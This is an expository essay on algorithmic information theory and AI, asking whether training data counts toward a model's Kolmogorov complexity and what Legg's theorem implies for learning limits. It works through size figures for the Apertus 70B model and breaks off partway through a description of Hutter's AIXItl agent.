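# Whether training data counts towards the complexity of an AI system, and what that implies for the limits on what it can learn

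## What is being measured: code, parameters and training data

Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. Researchers have since used it to derive limits on machine learning. Shane Legg, for example, proved that a program guaranteed to learn every pattern up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. These limits concern programs in general, so applying one to a modern AI system requires deciding which part of the system is the program.

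Code, parameters and training data differ in size by a factor of tens of millions. For a large language model, a neural network that generates text by predicting the next word or word fragment, engineers write perhaps a megabyte of training code. Running that code on a body of text sets the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and these fill a file of more than a hundred gigabytes. The text takes up tens of terabytes. Someone who counts only the code can call the system a one-megabyte program and conclude that there is very little it is guaranteed to learn. Counting the parameter file loosens the limit by a factor of more than a hundred thousand, and counting the text loosens it by another factor of several hundred. The disagreement is partly about what a learning limit should apply to, which is a hard question, and partly a confusion between different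 quantities, which arithmetic can clear up.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts, on a fixed universal computer. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) works through the standard examples. A million zeros have a tiny complexity, because a short loop can print them given the number one million, which takes about 30 bits in the paper's encoding. The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, but a fixed program can compute them, so their complexity is also a small constant plus about 30 bits. Every string can be output by the program "print x", so K(x) is never much more than the string's own length. A sequence of a million coin tosses almost never has a much shorter program, because there are too few short programs for most strings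 to have one. At most about one string in a million has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself.

Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. The length of y isn't counted. Let x be a million coin tosses, recorded as bits, and y the same sequence with every bit flipped. K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x without any input, is about a million bits, while K(x|y) is only the length of a short program that flips each bit of y. If y is instead an unrelated series of tosses, K(x|y) is still about a million bits. Much of the dispute is over whether training data should be treated as y, and so left out of the count.

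K depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. Attaching an interpreter turns a program in one language into a program in another, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects some figures for this constant. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits. John Tromp got a universal program in combinatory logic, a very spare formalism, down to 425 bits. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues guess 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on early interpreters that fitted into a few kilobytes of memory. A constant of 100,000 bits would be far larger than the complexity of the million zeros, so that complexity has no meaningful absolute value. The same constant is about one per cent of a megabyte of code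 and roughly a ten-millionth of a hundred-gigabyte file.

No program can compute K. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That string would then have a description of little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts its complexity of over a million bits. Bauwens and colleagues note that the same reasoning rules out even approximating K to within a fixed number of bits. Upper bounds are easy to find, however, because the length of any program that prints x is one.

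### The learner and the trained model

The learner is the training program before it has seen any data. The trained model is the fixed predictor that training produces, consisting of the model's code and parameters. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) writes the learner as a function T that takes a dataset D and returns a model T(D). The learner's complexity, K(T), is therefore a different number from the trained model's complexity, K(T(D)). Running the same T on Swiss legal texts and on chess games produces different models. "A program of size n" can refer to either the learner or the trained model.

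The distinction between a learner and a trained model is not entirely sharp. A trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, and Elmoznino and colleagues treat such a model as a learner whose dataset is the prompt. Anyone who applies a learning limit to a language model should therefore specify whether it concerns learning from the training data or from the prompt.

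### Training as a computation

Give the same training code the same data in the same order, with the same random seed (the number that starts the software's random-number generator), on a machine that always does its arithmetic in the same way. The same parameters come out, bit for bit. This makes it possible to describe the parameters without listing them:

1. Take the shortest program that prints the training code, the shortest that prints the data and the shortest that prints the seed. Their lengths are K(code), K(data) and K(seed).
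2. Put a wrapper in front of them that runs each in turn, then runs the training code on the data and the seed, and prints the parameters that result. The wrapper has some fixed length, c bits, whatever the model.
3. The whole thing is a program that outputs the parameters. K(parameters) is the length of the shortest such program, so it cannot be greater than the length of this one.

Hence

K(parameters) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c.

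The wrapper has to detect where one program stops and the next begins. The usual definition of K makes this possible by allowing only programs that mark their own end. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states a general rule that covers this case: for any computation f, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Processing a string can add at most the complexity of the processing program, plus a constant.

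If the data comes for free, its term drops out:

K(parameters | data) ≤ K(code) + K(seed) + c.

The one-megabyte figure is a correct upper bound on the information the parameters add for somebody who already has the whole training set, but it does not bound K(parameters), the complexity of the parameters on their own.

A cruder way to describe the parameters is to print the file, so K(parameters) is at most their stored size plus a constant. Compression can lower this bound, because a compressed copy of a network together with its decompressor is also a program that outputs the network, as *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) points out. A description of the full trained model also needs the model's code, so Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, count parameter bits and code bits separately and add them up.

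Training uses a lot of randomness, but the seed adds almost nothing to the system's complexity. Finzi and colleagues describe how JAX, a software library for machine learning, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A short program and a seed of perhaps 64 bits are therefore enough to specify seventy billion random starting values. If the engineers had chosen those values by tossing coins, at 16 bits each, specifying them would take over a trillion bits.

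The data term can greatly overestimate what the data contributes. Suppose a learner draws random parameter settings until one fits the training set. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) observes that the seed and the number of draws are enough to describe the result. If one setting in 2^100 fits, the number of draws takes about 100 bits to write down, whether the training set holds a kilobyte or a petabyte, because the data only determines when the search stops. Nobody trains language models this way, but the example shows how far the right-hand side of the inequality can exceed the left.

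Real training runs break the derivation's condition about arithmetic. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digit from a + (b + c), and the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training may add long lists of numbers in an order that varies from run to run. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) documents the resulting differences and tests deterministic replacements for the operations that cause them. Small differences can grow during training. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of the starting parameters leads to a vastly different final model. Chips can also malfunction. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists six interruptions from silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without raising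 an error.

An exact reconstruction needs a record of all these accidents, which adds a term:

K(parameters) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + K(hardware record) + c.

If the accidents are physically random, the record is as incompressible as a series of coin tosses, and it grows with the length of the run. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or word fragment), or about 6 × 10^24 operations for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. If, for illustration, the code, data and seed left the outcome of one operation in a billion open, and each outcome took one bit to record, the record would take up almost 800 terabytes. The stored size of the parameter file still caps the parameters' complexity, because a program could print the file instead of rerunning the training.

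Noise that reaches the parameters does not necessarily make the predictor more complex. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) notes that in networks with random starting values, the parameters have high complexity, but the function they compute may well be simple.

### The sizes for a 70-billion-parameter model

Most companies publish neither their training data nor their code, so outsiders cannot check both bounds. Apertus, a language model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, is an exception. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. The team released the parameters, the training code and the scripts that prepare the data (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) confirms that they trained the model from scratch. If they had started with an older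 model's parameters, the sum would also have to include that model's training data.

The parameter count can be checked against the dimensions in the two reports. The network has 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide. In each layer, the attention mechanism, which lets the model relate one token to another, has about 151 million parameters, and the feed-forward part, with its 43,008 hidden units, has about 705 million. The 80 layers together have 68.5 billion. Two tables for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, one for input and one for output, add 2.1 billion, for a total of 70.6 billion. At 16 bits each, these parameters take up 141 gigabytes, which is within one per cent of the round figure of 140. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has a somewhat different design and was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, is practically the same size.

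A small part of the information in that file is irrelevant to the predictions. Reordering the 43,008 hidden units in a layer, along with their connections on both sides, doesn't change what the network computes, except for rounding. Specifying one arbitrary ordering takes about 600,000 bits per layer, or 6 megabytes for the whole network, which is several times the assumed size of the training code.

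*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 3.94 characters per token for English text. At that rate, fifteen trillion tokens are 59 trillion characters, or roughly 60 terabytes at one byte per character. This is only approximate for Apertus, which has its own tokenizer and drew about 40 per cent of its text from other languages. Measuring the tokens directly gives a firmer number, because the model processes tokens rather than characters. Apertus's vocabulary has exactly 2^17 entries, so each token takes 17 bits, and the whole training set fits into 32 terabytes before any real compression.

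The megabyte of training code is an assumption. The Apertus code extends Megatron-LM, a training library from the chip maker NVIDIA, and Megatron-LM in turn depends on other libraries and compilers that a strict count would include. Even a gigabyte of code would change the 32-terabyte sum of code and data by only about 0.003 per cent, but it would make a count of the code alone a thousand times larger.

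| What is counted | Size | What it bounds from above, hardware noise aside |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 1 MB (assumed) | K(parameters given the data) |
| Stored parameters | 141 GB | K(parameters) |
| Code plus data, as tokens | 32 TB | K(parameters) |
| Code plus data, as raw text | about 60 TB | K(parameters) |

The last three rows are all upper bounds on the complexity of the trained model, so only the smallest matters. For this model, the smallest is the parameter file. The tokens are more than 200 times larger, and the raw text is more than 400 times larger. Counting the training data therefore cannot raise the trained model's complexity above 141 gigabytes. The terabyte figures measure the code and data together, which is a reasonable object to ask about but is different from the trained model.

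The parameter file has room for 0.075 bits per training token, so the code-plus-data bound becomes the smaller one only if the text compresses below that rate. This would require shrinking the text by a factor of 200. Ordinary compressors shrink text several-fold. More sophisticated schemes do better but are unlikely to reach that factor. They include prequential codes, which predict each item with a model trained on the earlier ones.

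If the training set is small enough, it is shorter than the parameter file, and the file size then overstates the complexity of the parameters. For a network of this size and 17-bit tokens, the two are equal in length at about 66 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of what Apertus used. Finzi and colleagues warn of this overstatement for large models trained on relatively little data. AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learns from its own games, is the extreme case because its only outside data is the rules of the game.

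Further training also changes the two bounds by different amounts. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues continued training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, which raised the code-plus-data bound by about 13 per cent. The parameter file grew by only about 2 gigabytes, for the new image and audio entries in the vocabulary, and would not have grown at all if the added data had been text.

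All of these figures are upper bounds, and the true complexity of the parameters could be far below 141 gigabytes. Chaitin proved that every formal system has a constant L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than L. Finzi and colleagues say that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. A direct proof that the Apertus parameters need even a megabyte is therefore unlikely, although almost all strings a megabyte long have a complexity of nearly a megabyte. Any reason to think that a trained model must be complex has to come from what the model can do, and Legg's theorem is an argument of that kind.

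## Legg's theorem: how complex a predictor must be

In 1964 Solomonoff described a method of prediction that works on every sequence a computer can generate. It takes all programs whose output matches the data so far and bases its prediction on what they output next, giving more weight to shorter programs. No computer can carry out this method, because no procedure can determine in general which programs will keep producing output. Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no program a computer can run is both similarly general and short. A program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n.

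### What counts as learning a sequence

In Legg's paper, a predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits and predicts the next bit. It must return an answer for every input, but there is no limit on the time or memory it can use. The sequences are infinite and computable, meaning that for each one, some program writes it out bit by bit forever. A sequence's complexity is again the length of the shortest program that produces it, so even an infinite sequence, such as 010101…, can be very simple.

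A predictor can learn to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it, so that after some number of bits, m, every prediction is correct. This criterion is very lenient, because m may be extremely large and nobody has to be able to tell when it has been reached. Legg traces it to work in learning theory by Barzdin and Gold around 1970.

Legg writes C_n for the set of all computable sequences with a complexity of at most n bits. The set is finite because there are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits. For n = 100, this allows up to 2.5 × 10^30 sequences. The theorem concerns predictors that can learn every sequence in C_n.

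The word "every" is essential, because a trivial predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. A sequence that starts with the results of a billion coin tosses, written as bits, and continues with zeros for ever almost certainly has a complexity close to a billion bits. Yet a program that always predicts 0 makes at most a billion errors on it and then none. Legg's other example is a random string that repeats for ever. A short program can learn every such sequence, however long the repeating block is, by finding the shortest block whose repetition fits everything so far and predicting that it will continue.

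### A sequence that contradicts the predictor

For any predictor p, Legg constructs a sequence on which every single prediction is wrong:

1. Run p on the empty string and write down the opposite of its prediction.
2. Run p on all the bits written so far and write down the opposite of its prediction.
3. Repeat step 2 for ever.

The procedure never gets stuck, because p returns an answer for every input. It is also a program, made up of p and a loop that calls p and flips the result. The loop has some fixed length, c bits, whatever p is. If ω is the sequence that comes out, then

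K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

To see this on a small scale, take a predictor that returns whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie:

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit of ω |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The predictor gets every bit wrong in 101010…, one of the simplest sequences there is. A programmer could add a rule that continues the alternation if there are at least two bits and they have alternated so far, and otherwise returns the more common bit. The improved predictor learns 101010… after two errors. Its contradicting sequence is 1001 followed by 101010… The third bit breaks the alternation, so the new rule no longer applies, and from then on the old rule gets every bit wrong. A third rule could deal with that sequence too, but the resulting longer program would have its own contradicting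 sequence.

The same problem applies to predictors that output probabilities. The contradicting program can simulate the predictor, estimate the probabilities, and always write the less likely bit. The predictor then never assigns the correct bit a probability much above one half, which is the level of random guessing.

### The lower bound

Suppose p can learn every sequence in C_n. It cannot learn ω, so ω is not in C_n, which means that K(ω) is greater than n. But K(ω) is at most K(p) + c. Therefore

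K(p) > n − c.

The proof implies that a megabyte of training code, which is 8 million bits, cannot have the guarantee for any n above 8 million plus a constant. This holds even with unlimited time and data, since the proof places no limit on either. Legg points out that the result also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses actions to collect rewards, because such a program has to predict the rewards.

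People sometimes confuse this theorem with the "no free lunch" theorems, which are weaker in one respect. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a simple version of a no free lunch theorem. Suppose a function maps each of the numbers 0 to 18 to one of the same 19 numbers, and we observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values at 0. Averaged over all these functions, no method of guessing beats chance. This result is open to the objection that nearly all of the functions are patternless and nobody expects to learn those. The objection doesn't apply to Legg's theorem, because every sequence in C_n has a pattern that some program of n bits captures completely.

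### A predictor that reaches the bound

Legg shows that a predictor can come close to the lower bound, with a complexity of n plus a logarithmic term. This predictor uses h, the number of programs of at most n bits that never stop producing output.

After observing k bits, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits. Among these h programs, it finds one whose first k bits match the observations and predicts that program's next bit. If matching programs disagree on the next bit, it uses the one that comes first in a fixed ordering. For large enough k, the h programs are exactly those that produce output forever, because all the others produce only finitely many bits. They include a program for every sequence in C_n. Eventually the observations rule out every program that generates a different sequence, and the predictor makes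 no further errors.

Suppose, in a toy version, that only four programs are short enough. Program A prints zeros for ever, and B prints 010101… for ever. C prints 0110 and stops. D prints 01 and then calculates for ever without printing anything else. Here h is 2. After observing 0101, the predictor runs all four programs until two of them, which can only be A and B, have printed five bits. B's output begins with 0101, so the predictor returns B's fifth bit, which is 0. Without h, it would have no general way to decide whether to keep waiting for D.

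Since h is less than 2^(n+1), it takes n + 1 bits to write down, plus roughly 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. When n is a million, the predictor's complexity is at most 1,000,041 bits plus a constant. The lower bound is a million bits minus a constant, so the two bounds differ by about 41 bits plus a constant.

Legg also shows that some individual sequences require a complex predictor. The proof uses a program that, at each step, copies whichever predictor shorter than n bits has made the fewest errors so far. In the sequence that contradicts this program at every step, the current leader is always wrong. If any of these predictors made only finitely many errors, the leader would eventually always be one of those predictors, and each further step would add an error to one of them. This is impossible because their total number of errors is finite. So no predictor shorter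 than n bits can learn the sequence, even though the sequence's own complexity is only n plus a logarithmic term. Most of that length encodes the number of valid predictors shorter than n bits, which the program needs for the same reason that the previous program needed h.

### Earlier impossibility results

The construction is older than Legg's paper. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a form of it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a formal logic of induction. Putnam required that a universal method eventually detect every computable pattern and that a computer be able to calculate its predictions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no method satisfies both conditions. The proof builds a sequence by adding, at each step, a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid made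 the related point that for any forecasting system there are sequences on which its probabilities do not match the actual frequencies. He added that a system that covers a family of probability distributions must be more complex than one for a single member of the family. Legg notes that Dawid did not deal with the complexity of the sequences themselves. Legg measures that complexity, and so shows not only that every predictor fails on some sequence but also how soon the failures must begin as complexity increases.

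Sterkenburg examines Leonid Levin's work as the most promising attempt to keep Solomonoff's method as an ideal that real programs could approach. Levin allowed the method to use probabilities that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that get closer over time but no indication of how close they are. Under this weaker requirement, a universal mixture of all such probabilities exists and belongs to the same class, so Putnam's argument no longer rules it out. But each prediction is a ratio of two approximated quantities, and a program can approximate the ratio only in an even weaker sense, in which later estimates may be worse than earlier ones. Anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and as with any other, some sequence contradicts its predictions.

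Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method in actual use, including deep neural networks, needs restrictive assumptions about its data. He is also sceptical of advice to approximate Solomonoff's method, because any approximation loses the universality that was supposed to be the method's advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues regard Solomonoff's method as the right ideal, but agree that it is incomputable. Both sides accept the impossibility result, but they disagree over whether an unattainable optimum can explain why real systems generalise.

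### Where limits on computing time come in

The theorem concerns the length of programs, not their running time. Legg notes that it extends easily to measures of complexity that also include computing time. Flipping one bit takes almost no time, so computing the contradicting sequence takes barely longer than computing the predictor's answers, and the same proof works. The extension requires using the same measure for both the sequence and the predictor.

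Legg proves that if only the sequences have to be fast, one small, fixed program can learn every sequence whose nth bit some program computes within 2^n steps for all large enough n. After observing n bits, this predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It then takes the first program, in a fixed order, that matches the observations and has produced at least n + 1 bits, and predicts bit n + 1 of its output. Eventually a correct program qualifies and no wrong one comes before it. The sequences can be of any complexity because the predictor tries longer programs as it observes more bits.

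This is consistent with the lower bound because of the predictor's own running time. A single prediction after n bits can take about 4^(n+1) steps, so the sequence that contradicts its predictions is too slow to compute to belong to the class. The running time also makes the predictor useless in practice. After 40 bits, or five characters of text, one prediction would take up to about 5 × 10^24 steps, roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run of Apertus.

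So the sequences that force a predictor with unlimited time to be complex are those that take an enormous number of steps to compute. For n = 300, the limit of 2^n steps is about 2 × 10^90, and Legg notes that a faster-growing limit, such as 2^(2^n), would work equally well. It is hard to see how any physical process could produce computable data that exceeds such limits again and again. The theorem by itself therefore gives little reason to think that a program with unlimited time must be long to learn the patterns in the physical world. Real programs have limited time, so the relevant limit for them is the version that counts time for both the generator and the predictor. Legg suggests restricting both, and perhaps also asking how quickly a predictor learns, but he says that this makes the analysis much harder.

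### The incompleteness result

Legg's last theorem limits what a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, can prove about predictors. If the system is consistent and can express statements of the form "program p can learn every sequence in C_n", then there is a number m such that, for every n greater than m, the system cannot prove the statement for any program, even though it is true of infinitely many programs.

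The proof resembles Chaitin's argument about the complexity of specific strings. A program can search all possible proofs in the system for a proof that some p can learn every sequence in C_n, and print p as soon as it finds one. This program has to contain the axioms, the search procedure and the number n, so its length is a constant plus a term of the order of log n. If the search succeeded, the complexity of p would be no greater than that length. But by the lower bound, the complexity of p is greater than n − c. For large n, these cannot both be true, so the search must fail. Legg estimates that m is of the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

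The value of h therefore also cannot be proved once n is large. If the axioms could prove the value of h for n = 2,000, they could also prove that Legg's construction with that h works, which is impossible if m is 1,000. Somebody could guess the right 2,001 bits by luck and have the predictor, but could never prove from the axioms that it works.

Legg infers that the development of very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. That is a fair description of how machine learning developed, but the theorem only partly supports the inference, because it rules out proofs of just one especially demanding guarantee. Legg's time-limited predictor is a counterexample to any broader reading. He gives a one-page proof that this small program can learn an infinite class of sequences with no upper limit on their complexity.

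### Training data

Legg's predictors learn from unlimited data, and at every step they receive the entire sequence so far. This data doesn't add to K(p), which is the complexity of the program before any observations. But a short program that learns a repeating gigabyte has to keep that gigabyte in memory, so one could say that the program and its memory together have grown to a gigabyte. Why doesn't this growth raise the limit on what it can learn?

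The contradicting sequence ω contains almost no information beyond what is already in the predictor p. Anyone who has p can reproduce the first trillion bits of ω by running the flipping procedure a trillion times. Given p, the complexity of those bits is the few dozen bits needed to specify the number one trillion, plus a constant. The predictor's memory fills up, but only with data that follows from its own code. The limit therefore holds however long the learner observes the sequence.

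A separate corpus is different, because its content does not have to depend on the learner. Suppose engineers run the training code on a corpus D, freeze the parameters, and use the trained model to predict a new sequence. The trained model is then the program p in Legg's theorem. Its complexity can be as high as K(code) + K(D), plus small terms for the seed and the wrapper, but no higher than the size of the parameter file. A program that contradicts the trained model has to contain either the model or the code and corpus needed to rebuild it. For Apertus, the ceiling on the guarantee rises from about 8 million bits to at most 1.1 trillion, the size of the parameter file.

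A learner that keeps adjusting its parameters after reading D, rather than freezing them, is also harder to contradict, because a program that predicts its later behaviour needs D too. This depends on D coming first and from another source.

Wyeth draws the same line in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay that applies the theorem to how transparent an AI system can be. The learning algorithm for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is fairly simple. But the learning that people usually compare to Solomonoff's method takes place within the prompt, after training, and a language model does this learning. Wyeth calls the language model "a highly complicated object".

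A higher ceiling allows a system to predict more, but doesn't ensure that it will. If engineers set 70 billion parameters by tossing coins, the result would have a complexity of about a trillion bits and would predict nothing. To have the guarantee up to n, a predictor needs n bits of a particular kind, such as the number h in Legg's existence proof.

An ordinary corpus does not contain h, which is almost incompressible. If a program much shorter than n could print h, combining that program with Legg's construction would give a predictor that violates the lower bound. So h cannot follow from a modest number of facts. A corpus such as the one used for Apertus may well have a complexity of trillions of bits, but these bits record people's names, election results, the wording of contracts and many other accidental facts that have no bearing on which programs run for ever. Clever processing cannot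 turn them into information about which programs do. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no small program can create information about a given object, even with random numbers.

Mathematical texts are a partial exception, because some prove that particular programs never stop. But by the incompleteness result, if m is about 1,000, all the proofs that follow from a fixed set of axioms can establish h only up to an n of about 1,000. That is roughly 125 bytes of the required kind of information, however large the corpus is.

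A reader who replied to Wyeth makes the same point using Chaitin's constant instead of h. This constant is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. A predictor could store its first few digits and run more and more programs, for longer and longer, until the share that has halted reaches the stored value. The predictor could then use the time this took as a limit on how long to wait for any program to halt. Each additional binary digit halves, on average, the share of programs for which this limit is too short. These digits would be extremely useful to a general predictor, but no one knows how to collect them by downloading text.

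Counting the corpus therefore raises the ceiling on the guarantee a great deal, but probably raises the guarantee itself very little. People who cite Legg's theorem against small learners are arguing about the ceiling, and so are people who answer that the training data makes the system large.

### A guarantee and actual performance

A real system can fall far below this ceiling. A program of a few lines can generate the sequence that has a 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a 0 everywhere else. A language model with frozen parameters and a fixed context window (the stretch of recent text that it can take as input) cannot learn to predict it. Once the gaps between the 1s are longer than the window, the model's input is all zeros before each 1 and also before most of the 0s. It has to make the same prediction in both cases, so it will be wrong infinitely often. Its limited memory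 therefore caps its guarantee at a complexity of perhaps a few hundred bits, although its parameters take up more than a trillion bits. Legg's predictors have no such window, and a language model with an external notepad could keep a count of the positions.

We can infer very little from this failure about how well the model writes contracts or finds errors in software. The theorem limits what a program can do on the worst sequence in a very large set. It doesn't establish how often such sequences occur or how the program performs on the others. In principle, users could find a trillion-bit program useless and a program of a few hundred bits excellent on everything they ever give it.

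*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) presents positive results about actual performance alongside the impossibility theorem. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each weighted by its plausibility, and updates the weights as data comes in. Suppose one hypothesis on the list is true and has initial weight w. If the learner averages the predictions of all hypotheses according to their weights, its expected total error over all time is at most ln(1/w), where the error at each step is a squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. If the weight is 2^−L, where L is the length of the hypothesis in bits, the limit is about 0.69 L. The expected total error of a learner without a teacher is therefore no more than the number of bits a teacher would need to state the true hypothesis.

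This guarantee depends heavily on how the learner uses its hypotheses. If it always follows the single most plausible hypothesis, Legg and colleagues give a limit of 21/w. For a true hypothesis of 100 bits, averaging guarantees a total error of at most 69, while following the most plausible hypothesis guarantees only that the error stays below about 3 × 10^31. They add that the actual error is much smaller than this worst-case limit in many important cases.

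Prior data directly affects the averaging guarantee. If a corpus raises the weight of the true hypothesis from 2^−1000 to 2^−10, the limit on later errors falls from 693 to 7. A corpus can do this without containing anything like h if it is relevant to the hypotheses that matter for the next task, as English text is when the task is to predict other English text.

All of this depends on the true hypothesis being on the list. To guarantee that for any computable data, the list must include every computable hypothesis, but no computer can run a learner with such a list. Legg and colleagues conclude that no implementable algorithm can learn all computable data.

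Ebtekar and colleagues describe more exactly which information helps. They give Solomonoff's method access to background information, which for a pretrained system may be the training data or the parameters, and compare it with an arbitrary rival predictor on a particular string of data. Up to a constant, the rival's total loss in bits can be lower than the method's by at most the amount of information about that string that is in the rival's code but missing from the background. The rival's overall complexity doesn't matter. For example, a program with an endless supply of random bits is infinitely complex but has hardly any advantage, because the random bits are unrelated to the data.

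The comparison still involves a method that no computer can run, so we can't use it to measure how good a particular language model is. But it separates two requirements that K(p) merges. Legg's theorem sets a minimum complexity for a predictor that is guaranteed to succeed on all simple sequences. Success on one source of data requires information about that source, which may be much less than this minimum, or may be something that a corpus supplies very well.

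Some critics of the theorem would prefer to base the limit on the world's complexity instead of the agent's. If the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe fit into a program of w bits, then everything that happens is the output of that program. Any record a sensor makes has a complexity of at most w bits, plus the address of the sensor in space and time, plus a constant. A predictor of about that complexity exists for each such record, since it can contain the program that generates the record. If w is small, it seems that even a very general predictor could be small.

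This proposal has three weaknesses. First, an agent observes the universe through a few sensors at one place in it, so it has to learn its location as well as the laws. In a large universe, the address that specifies this location may be longer than the laws. Second, if quantum events are truly random, a sensor's record keeps gaining complexity and is not a computable sequence, so the theorem does not apply to it. Third, the proposal doesn't really replace Legg's limit, because it changes the set of sequences. The lower bound holds only for predictors that must learn all sequences of a given complexity, and one simple world produces only a small selection of these.

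A simple world could also contain somebody who runs the contradicting procedure. Anyone can download the Apertus parameters and write a short script that computes the model's next-token probabilities and always outputs the least likely token. This is practical because the script needs only one run of the model per token. The model would predict the output very badly, while a second system with a copy of the same parameters and the script could predict it perfectly. Text on the internet is not produced this way, but opponents in games, markets and computer security do sometimes study a system in order to do what it is least likely to predict, and the worst case is a more realistic guide in those settings.

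## The case for counting only the code

Legg's theorem concerns the complexity of a predictor before it has seen any data, so applying it to the training code alone is consistent with how it is stated. On the broader view behind this practice, the complexity of general AI is the length of the program that learns. A trained model is one product of that program, and its parameters reflect the particular data it was trained on. Researchers have to find the program, but the books, photographs and web pages already exist, and the same program can learn from any of them. The relevant measure on this view is K(parameters | data), which is at most about a megabyte for Apertus.

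### Design effort

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued for this view in 2020. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky's debate over how suddenly AI might advance had raised the question of how much of an AI system's size is architecture (the design that does the learning) and how much is content (what the system has learned or been told). Byrnes considered the information in the parameters irrelevant, because training sets them automatically. A programmer can change a network from 10 layers to 100 by typing one more zero. The larger network may need more computing power and more examples, but it doesn't take ten times as much work to design. Byrnes would rather count the hours programmers spend giving a system knowledge and abilities for particular domains.

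He thought machine learning needed fairly little of this work, since its methods carry over from one domain to another. His example was batch normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range during training. Programmers can use the same version for translating text and for marking out the objects in an image.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network has millions of parameters. They add that the code is more useful than the parameters to anyone who wants to change the system, because they can adapt the learning rule, architecture and training objective to a new task, whereas the parameters alone only give them a system for the old one. This was a reasonable description of image networks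 in 2019, but it is much less true of language models, because developers now routinely build new systems on parameters that somebody else has trained.

Lillicrap and Kording also think that competence can be complex even when the learning rule is simple. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody is born knowing these facts, and no short rule generates them. Most of the information in a working system comes from a complicated world, so Lillicrap and Kording expect broadly capable systems to be hard or impossible to compress to a small size.

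Byrnes's argument is a good reason to leave the parameters out of an estimate of design work, but the length of the remaining code is a poor measure of that work. An idea that fits in ten lines of code can take decades to find, while a programmer can import a million lines in a second.

### AIXI

The best-known short recipe for general intelligence is AIXI, an agent that Hutter (2003) describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a reward from its environment. It predicts the results of each possible action with Solomonoff's weighted mixture of all programs, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose well later. The definition fits into a line or two of mathematics, but no computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's method.

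Hutter therefore constructed a second agent, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. Its user sets three limits: l, the greatest length of a candidate program in bits; t, the number of steps a candidate may take per cycle; and l_P, the length of a proof in bits. The agent then works as follows:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits. Keep those that encode a valid proof that some program never overestimates its future reward.
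2. Discard all programs longer than l.
3. Run each remaining program on everything that has happened so far. Each one outputs an action and a figure for the reward it expects. If a program takes more than t steps, its figure counts as zero.
4. Carry out the action that comes with the highest figure.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

The proofs are necessary because a program that promised an enormous reward for a useless action would otherwise win every time.

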